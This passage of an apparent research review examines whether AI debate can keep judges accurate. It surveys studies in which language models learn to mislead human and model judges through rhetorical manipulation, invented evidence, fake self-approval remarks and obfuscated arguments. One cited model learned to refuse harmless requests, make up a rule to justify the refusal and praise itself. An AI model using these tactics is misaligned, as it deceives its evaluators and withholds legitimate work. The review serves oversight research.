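Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave the persuader more help. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty. A language model wrote the arguments, and the judges read only the debate, not the story.

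The researchers then had the model rewrite one side's arguments with one of four manipulations:

- Anchoring keeps returning to a fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- Jargon describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.
- The fallacy version uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.

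Neither side was allowed to invent facts. The side accusing the culprit got the manipulations as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the effect of the rhetoric can be separated from the effect of being right.

Across 369 people who each judged one debate, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that normally won half its debates would win about 59 percent with a manipulation.

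The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, since only a fraction of the judges saw each manipulation. The verbosity figure is also hard to interpret because the longer argument contained another relevant reason, which a sensible judge might give weight to.

Six language models judged the debates before any person saw them. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and no model changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. In one story, five of the six models had identified the culprit, but all five changed their verdicts after reading a version in which the other side's case was full of jargon. The six models served as surrogate judges, which stand in for the real judge while an attacker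 improves the attack.

The researchers had discarded the versions that failed on models, so the 8.6 points don't measure what happens when a debater simply uses more jargon. That figure also doesn't show the most that such an attack could achieve, because the researchers accepted any version that moved one model. An attacker could generate thousands of versions, keep those that fooled all six models, test them on people and then improve the most successful ones.

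The opponent was also weaker than a real one, because the researchers rewrote one side's text and left the other side's unchanged. The unchanged side therefore never responded to the manipulation, for example by telling the judge that the forensic vocabulary added nothing. Such a response might have helped, since the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it only 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But that difference may instead arise because people who spot manipulation are better judges.

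Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. They may be right, but each story always used the same order, and there were only four stories, so the two in which the culprit's accuser went first may just have been easier. Overall, the judges were right only about half the time, and people who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway than people with strong evidence.

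### Practising on stand-ins for people

Liu and colleagues told the model which manipulations to use and did not study whether debaters would learn them through training. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI adversaries that found their own methods, though on tasks much simpler than debate. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes got a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, aiming to make people favour one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

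The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then froze this network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose its target square 70 percent of the time. The adversary had learned to place the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

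The adversary did a little better against the network, at 76 percent, so the attack lost some strength when it moved to people. An attack lost much more strength when the adversary had trained against a poor stand-in for people. Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, which makes choices differently from people, and it reached only 58 percent against the network that imitated people.

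In a second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one. An adversary that only chose the order of the symbols, without seeing anyone's responses, raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, an adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid people generously at first to win their trust and later kept most of the money.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) used a similar method on 25 teams of people working with an AI assistant. The assistant did nothing harmful for ten rounds, then attacked for fifteen, using a model of human behaviour. The teams' average score fell below the level projected from the first ten rounds. Attacks that used a model learned from data did more damage than those that used a model based on cognitive theory. The evidence is modest because the study had few teams and compared their scores with a projection.

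*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained persuaders closest to debaters. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In another, it wrote a program. The models were trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but stand-ins for people supplied the feedback. For the stories, the stand-ins were two models trained on human ratings, one specific to the task and one general. For the programs, the researchers watched people check code and found that they mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

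They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to evaluate the models' work from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
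| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. They learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. On the stories, people also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence, so discarding the verdicts they were unsure of would not have removed those mistakes.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the training code. The models that supplied the rewards were never given the stories. The code also cut the stories so short that, for 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the model in training could not have worked out the answer. Because that model had almost no way to earn a reward by answering correctly, it learned to make its answers sound convincing.

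They retrained only in the general-ratings setting, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the misleading behaviour in training disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. They found similar, milder problems in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of the result there.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that they withheld the story from the reward models on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs short is common in reinforcement learning.

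The study is poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, as its critics say, but its problems matter less for judging how easily people can be fooled. An attacker would willingly remove every honest route to a reward, and the faulty code did roughly that. A persuader trained on a crude stand-in got people to approve 18 to 24 percentage points more of its wrong answers, though those people had no one to tell them that the evidence was invented.

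### Strong persuaders without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

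Human experts may therefore be poor substitutes for strong AI debaters in a test. Even if an experimenter held a tournament and kept only the winners, much as Irving and Askell considered in 2019, those winners could still be less persuasive than existing AI systems.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A word limit like the one in Carro and colleagues' debates might therefore remove much of the advantage.

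Covert persuasion worked far less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be less than one point. A single open conversation moved views about ten times as much.

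The small figure averages over everyone who got the chatbot, including people who may rarely have discussed the subject with it. It is little evidence that debate judges would be hard to sway, since debaters argue openly and the judge has to read what they write.

Neither study had an opponent who could answer the AI, and neither measured how often people reached a wrong verdict. A tester can't count a change of mind about basic income as a mistake. These studies show that AI can shift people's opinions, but developers of debate need to know whether it can shift them towards a false answer while another AI argues for the true one.

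### Learning from human verdicts

Training debaters on human judges' verdicts over many rounds, with both sides improving, would make the test much harder. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues mention several projects that trained or optimised debaters, some with model judges, but describe none that used human verdicts for training. Someone may still have tried it. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training their adversaries directly on people but called it unfeasible, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many responses.

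The table runs roughly from the persuaders that had adapted least to people to those that had adapted most.

| Study | Persuader | How it was prepared | Feedback from the people it faced | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Two copies of a language model | Instructions only | None | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | One language model | Instructions only | Questions during the session | No |
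| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot | Hidden instructions to persuade | Users' messages over eight weeks | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI systems and human experts | Practice and a tournament for the human experts | Replies during the conversation | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model with a chosen manipulation | Selection on six surrogate judges | None | Yes, but with fixed text |
| *Learning to Lie* | AI assistant | Reinforcement learning with models of human behaviour | Ten rounds with each team before the attack | No |
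| Wen and colleagues | Language models | Reinforcement learning on stand-ins for evaluators | A pilot study that shaped the programming reward | No |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | AI adversaries in simple games | Reinforcement learning on a network that imitated people | Each choice as people made it, except in the key-pressing task | No |
| None of these studies | Debaters | Reinforcement learning on human verdicts | A verdict after every debate | Yes |

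## What happens when debaters are trained against a model judge?

Models trained against a judge without an opponent often learn to fool the judge. An opponent can prevent much of this, but may also learn to fool the judge. In an experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the judge stayed reliable much longer with debate than without it. In a similar experiment by another team, the judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the answers kept improving.

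### Training as an adaptive attack

These experiments use a frozen judge, whose parameters stay the same while the debater's change. For each question, the debater writes several answers and the judge scores them. Training then makes the debater more likely to write answers like the ones that scored above average.

Training a debater against a model judge uses the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating that Nasr and colleagues used to break defenses for language models. The reward leads the debater to make whatever arguments the judge wrongly accepts, even if nobody intends an attack.

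The usual sign of judge hacking is that the reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this pattern by letting a "gold-standard" model stand in for the truth. Another sign is that the judge's verdicts match the truth less and less. Brown-Cohen and Kenton measure the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

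$$\text{MCC}=\frac{R_{+}W_{-}-R_{-}W_{+}}{\sqrt{(R_{+}+R_{-})(W_{+}+W_{-})(R_{+}+W_{+})(R_{-}+W_{-})}}.$$

Here $R_{+}$ and $R_{-}$ are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ are the corresponding numbers for wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. In the invented example below, Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are always right.

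| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 59 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Someone who watched only Alice's reward would mistake her tricks for progress and might mistake Bob's for good criticism, but the MCC falls in both cases. Researchers can calculate the MCC only if they know which solutions are right, so most of these experiments use mathematics or programming.

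### A critic with a word limit

An early result was encouraging. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could see only in quotations. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and only debate had this effect. But the researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the study couldn't show whether training leads a debater to choose right answers.

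Brown-Cohen and Kenton let Alice choose. They trained a debater of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

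A single model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. Each player could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was their share of the votes. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, and he lost reward if he exceeded the limit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the judge rewarded her without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program rewarded her for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well a perfect judge would do.

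| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. After the peak, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer with Bob than without him, when it fell steadily and further training made Alice worse. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

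The two-point gain is also less certain than the published statistics suggest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They did only three training runs without Bob, four with him and one with true answers.

Debate training was also slower, because its learning rate was a quarter of the usual one and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This may explain some of the delay in judge hacking. But when Brown-Cohen and Kenton matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, both players seemed to have mostly stopped improving by about 40 percent of the way through training. Accuracy held up well after that, so slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

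The transcripts show that without Bob, Alice learned to add remarks approving her own work, written as if they came from Bob or the judge. About 90 percent of her solutions included such remarks by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 is typed before lunch. The problem was to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after letter 8 is typed and is always typed next, and answered 128. But letter 9 might already have been typed before lunch, or might come anywhere among the remaining letters, so the correct answer is 704. The judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted it.

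In a debate on another problem, Alice gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected her answer.

### What the critic learned

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, as a critic should, but he also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions.

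Without the word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs. They think players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

The limit fixed this problem, but a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also resembles the older defenses that blocked one known attack. Nobody knows whether a stronger Bob could find a short trick that works as well as a long critique.

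Brown-Cohen and Kenton also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice fooled it very quickly. Bob's critique slowed this down, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped further. With that reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply.

In the debates, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading problems, and Alice replied in capital letters. Her first answers still improved, which is more encouraging for someone who wants only those answers than for someone who wants to trust the debate.

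In another test, Alice's instructions were to give a wrong answer and make it convincing, but training overrode them and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This suggests that solving the problem was an easier way to win than lying. It also means that a tester who only tells a model to lie may learn little about how a trained debater would behave.

Finally, Brown-Cohen and Kenton gave Bob the true answers as a training signal. Bob easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth. Perhaps the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Either way, a critic that can identify the right answer may still fail to convince the judge.

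### Better answers from a worse judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate while judge hacking got worse. Carro and colleagues also report both effects. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and denounced it in the second, when the other debater could no longer reply.

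A debater can learn mathematics even from such a judge, because training compares the debater's attempts with one another, and low rewards can still favor right solutions. In the last row of the invented example, the judge accepts 33 percent of Alice's right solutions and 5 percent of her wrong ones, so she does far better by being right.

When Alice fools the judge instead, the figures are 98 and 75 percent. She has less incentive to be right, and none once her tricks work every time. Bob can also remove her incentive by getting every solution rejected, because her right and wrong attempts then earn the same reward. This may have happened when Brown-Cohen and Kenton removed the word limit.

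| Feature | Brown-Cohen and Kenton | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard, with much left to learn | Easier, and mostly within the debaters' ability at the start |
| Limit on text | 50 to 150 words for a critique | 768 word-pieces for reasoning |
| Judge during training | Reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |
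| Solution accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Kept rising |

Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference. If 95 percent of solutions are right, a critic can win only 5 percent of debates honestly and has to mislead the judge to win any more. Harder problems give the critic more real mistakes to find.

The word limit probably matters more. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's preliminary runs, the critic took over without the limit, even on hard problems. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, and Wells and colleagues reported a single run of each method, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each feature contributed.

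Which measure matters depends on what the developer will keep. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first answer, so her accuracy matters most to them, and both experiments succeeded by that measure. A developer who also wants to use the judge's verdicts needs the judge to stay reliable. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, relies on debates as a final check of research papers. The judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment would be a poor choice for this because it would reject a lot of sound research.

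### Searching instead of training

Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes use best-of-N sampling instead. A model writes $N$ answers, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change, but the selected answers show what the judge rewards. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between the judge's score and the true score is similar under best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

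Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied this idea to both sides of a debate in 2026. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge gave every pair a score $J(a,c)$, its estimate of the chance that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$. The search approximates

$$\max_a\ \min_c\ J(a,c),$$

which means choosing the solution that holds up best against its most damaging critique. If one solution scores 0.9 before any critique but 0.2 after the best one, and another drops only from 0.7 to 0.6, the search picks the second.

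To vary the pressure, Arcadia Alignment calculated what would happen if each side could choose from only $n$ random draws. If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the one at rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2 percent chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and about 18 percent when $n$ is 10. The researchers could therefore study many levels of pressure without generating new text. Even so, writing the debates, with 20 replies to each critique, cost about $500 per question.

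The main study's 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When the search used only the judge on programming problems, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often. On the puzzles, the same search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge doesn't always lower accuracy.

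Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming problems and proofs. Letting the first debater reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the first debater more thinking time didn't match the gains on programming problems and puzzles, so additional text alone doesn't explain those gains.

Overall, choosing the most damaging critique made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one. It helped on some programming problems, where a strong critic could calculate an example that broke the program, but it made things worse on one problem where the critic couldn't find such an example. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly because averaging over them made the judge's score less noisy.

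This seems to conflict with Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who found that debates with a fixed critic did no better than training Alice alone. One possible reason is that a debater can learn a fixed critic's blind spots over thousands of rounds of training, while Arcadia Alignment's debater could only choose among its existing answers. The sample was also small, and Arcadia Alignment says its results can't show whether optimising the critic helps, hurts or does nothing.

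A more general weakness of best-of-N as a test of a judge is that it searches separately on each question, so a trick found on one can't be reused on the next. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that ways of fooling the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem calls for different mathematics. Best-of-N can therefore show that a judge is weak, but a judge that passes might still fail when debaters are trained against it.

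### Answers that fool other judges too

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest example of the effect its title describes. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

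Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it got about 84 percent right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points. A model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept. But developers want debate for difficult questions, where models are wrong more often.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. Zhou combined judges from three model families into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterward. Training directly against a panel made the problem worse, and a larger judge outside the panel went from accepting 56 percent of wrong answers to 85 percent. As with juries, adding judges helped little because they made many of the same mistakes.

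A different change worked much better. Telling the judge to recompute the answer still left it accepting 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the other one, the figure fell to 1.2 percent. If the judge's answer really is independent and it accepts only exact matches, then

$$\Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong answer}]\le 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the share of those problems that the judge solves correctly. Zhou's judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, so the limit was about 7 percent.

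Having the judge commit to an answer first is a good fix when it can answer the question, but debate is meant for questions beyond the judge's ability. In a programming test, this fix made Zhou's weakest judge slightly easier to fool, because most of the programs that judge wrote were wrong.

Whether training produces judge hacking also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the training with a model from Google's Gemma family, three of five runs produced judge hacking. A developer who saw only one of the other two could easily have concluded that the judge was safe. Zhou points out that none of these models faced an opponent, so the results are closer to consultancy than to debate. Wang (2026) found the same pattern without an opponent in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, where judges accepted more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

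A stronger judge may not detect the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Only some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score.

Models trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from the gold standard fell. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with both their judges and the gold standard. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule to justify the refusal and praise its own response.

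The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, but the judge still failed to catch it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. On that benchmark, the small model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with a baseline model and ranked above several much more capable systems.

For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking debate training with a more powerful judge that isn't used in the training. Liu, Yu and colleagues' result shows how that check can fail. A test that stopped early could also have missed the problem, because the gold-standard judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before climbing quickly. In this case, reading a few outputs revealed more than either judge's scores did.

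### A good score before training

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, such scores did not predict how the judges would fail in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, a judge without reasoning scored 89.7 when it had a written marking guide, and a reasoning judge scored 85.9. Training against the judge without reasoning caused obvious reward hacking, while training against the reasoning judge produced the strategy that fooled the gold standard too.

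*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise reports that four judges performed similarly before training but differed in how robust they were during it, and that the more capable judges tended to be more robust.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A trick affects training only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

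$$\text{exposure}=N\times\Pr[\text{model tries the trick}]\times\Pr[\text{judge accepts it}],$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers, a trick that the model tries 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but the model tries only 0.2 percent of the time earns one reward about every two steps. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second trick, but training will probably find the first one sooner.

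Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments with seven judges. A model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them, and each time the first trick it learned was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12. In a comparison of two related judges on hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge (97.9 percent) in all three runs and the less accurate judge (93.3 percent) in one.

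They also tested how well different measures predicted which tricks a model would exploit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974 and the judge's accuracy scored 0.379. The comparison puts accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because it is a single number for each judge and can't distinguish one trick from another. Still, more accurate judges were not safer in these runs.

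Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, perhaps because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average of a group of eight. If a trick wins and the other seven answers fail, its reward is 7/8 above the average. If six honest answers also win, its reward is only 1/8 above the average, so training reinforces the trick one-seventh as strongly.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach their small model the tricks beforehand, because it almost never used them on its own. Without that preparation, it exploited no judge within 300 steps. Exposure can therefore rank tricks that testers already know about but not reveal new ones.

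## How far does the comparison between classifiers and debate judges hold?

The comparison is a good guide to testing a judge, but it is less useful for interpreting one successful attack. Unlike an image classifier, a debate judge also hears from an opponent who has a reason to expose the attack. Human judges are slow and give the attacker no gradient to follow, and a developer can change the judge. These differences make an attack harder, but a debater in training can partly get around each of them. Debate judges are worse off in one respect, because nobody can restrict an argument to a small change, as researchers often do with attacks on images.

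### An opponent with a reason to object

Debate rewards Bob for pointing out Alice's tricks to the judge, whereas the image classifiers had no one to tell them that an image had been altered. If Bob can spot a trick and explain it, Alice loses the debate, and training moves her away from using it. A judge who is easy to fool alone might therefore be hard to fool in a debate, in which case a test without Bob would underrate the judge.

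Bob can correct the judge only if he finds the flaw in a false argument and the judge believes him. If Bob finds the flaw in 80 percent of false arguments and the judge accepts his correction 90 percent of the time, he succeeds for 72 percent of false arguments. But Alice chooses the arguments, and she can learn to prefer those where Bob is less likely to find the flaw or the judge is less likely to believe him.

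*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how much a critic helps. One model tried to solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of it criticized the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its solution without a critic. The score in the table gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. A judge that always agreed with Opus 4.6 would be right 61 percent of the time but score only 38 out of 100.

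| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
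| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a sample of correct programming verdicts. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Those judges became 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong solution, which is the mistake that would reward a liar. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once there was a critic and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony, so an opponent can apparently make a weak judge less careful.

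Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics as a subject, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In one of the five, debate won only because consultancy made the judge worse. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it read only the solution, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy.

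The judges also followed critics who were wrong. The stronger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

A commenter objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The critic could side with the solver, and nobody trained either of them to win. The study therefore shows when a helpful critic improves a verdict, but not what an opponent rewarded for winning would do. Trained critics have sometimes learned to mislead the judge.

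Competition alone doesn't prevent hacking either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, also tested a judge that saw two solutions, with the preferred one rewarded. The solver learned to hack this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge's preference depended on more than which solution was correct.

### Flaws that nobody can find

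Bob can't expose a flaw if he can't find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debates between people on physics questions. They had no remedy for it, though they had found remedies for several simpler tricks. If a debater exploited an ambiguous word, for example, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued and so couldn't pick the most convenient meaning.

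They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number. Splitting the claims again only moves the difficulty to narrower ranges.

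The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works, but that proof is long too, and the dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each of which the opposing debater calls flawed. The honest argument has no wrong steps, and the dishonest one has very few. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

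Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They worried more about the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no reliable way to tell it from an honest one. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 claims each before they were even half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim.

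Obfuscation resembles gradient masking in that a search fails to find a weakness that is still there. With the image classifiers, though, the attacker did the searching, and better methods usually found the weakness. In debate the honest side has to search, and there may be no fast way to find it.

### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim. In the last round, a person says whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's probability was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the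 other direction. Earlier rounds use a similar bet to check that Bob's probabilities are consistent with one another.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten smaller claims that must all be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true, but says there is no chance that all ten are, so he rejects the main claim. If Alice picks one and bets that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

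$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

The opposite bet also averages zero. Alice can profit only if she knows better than Bob where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. If all ten claims are true and Bob gives the same answers as before, he has rejected a true conclusion while being only 10 points off on each part. The proof therefore needs an assumption called stability. If each smaller claim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

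$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\epsilon,$$

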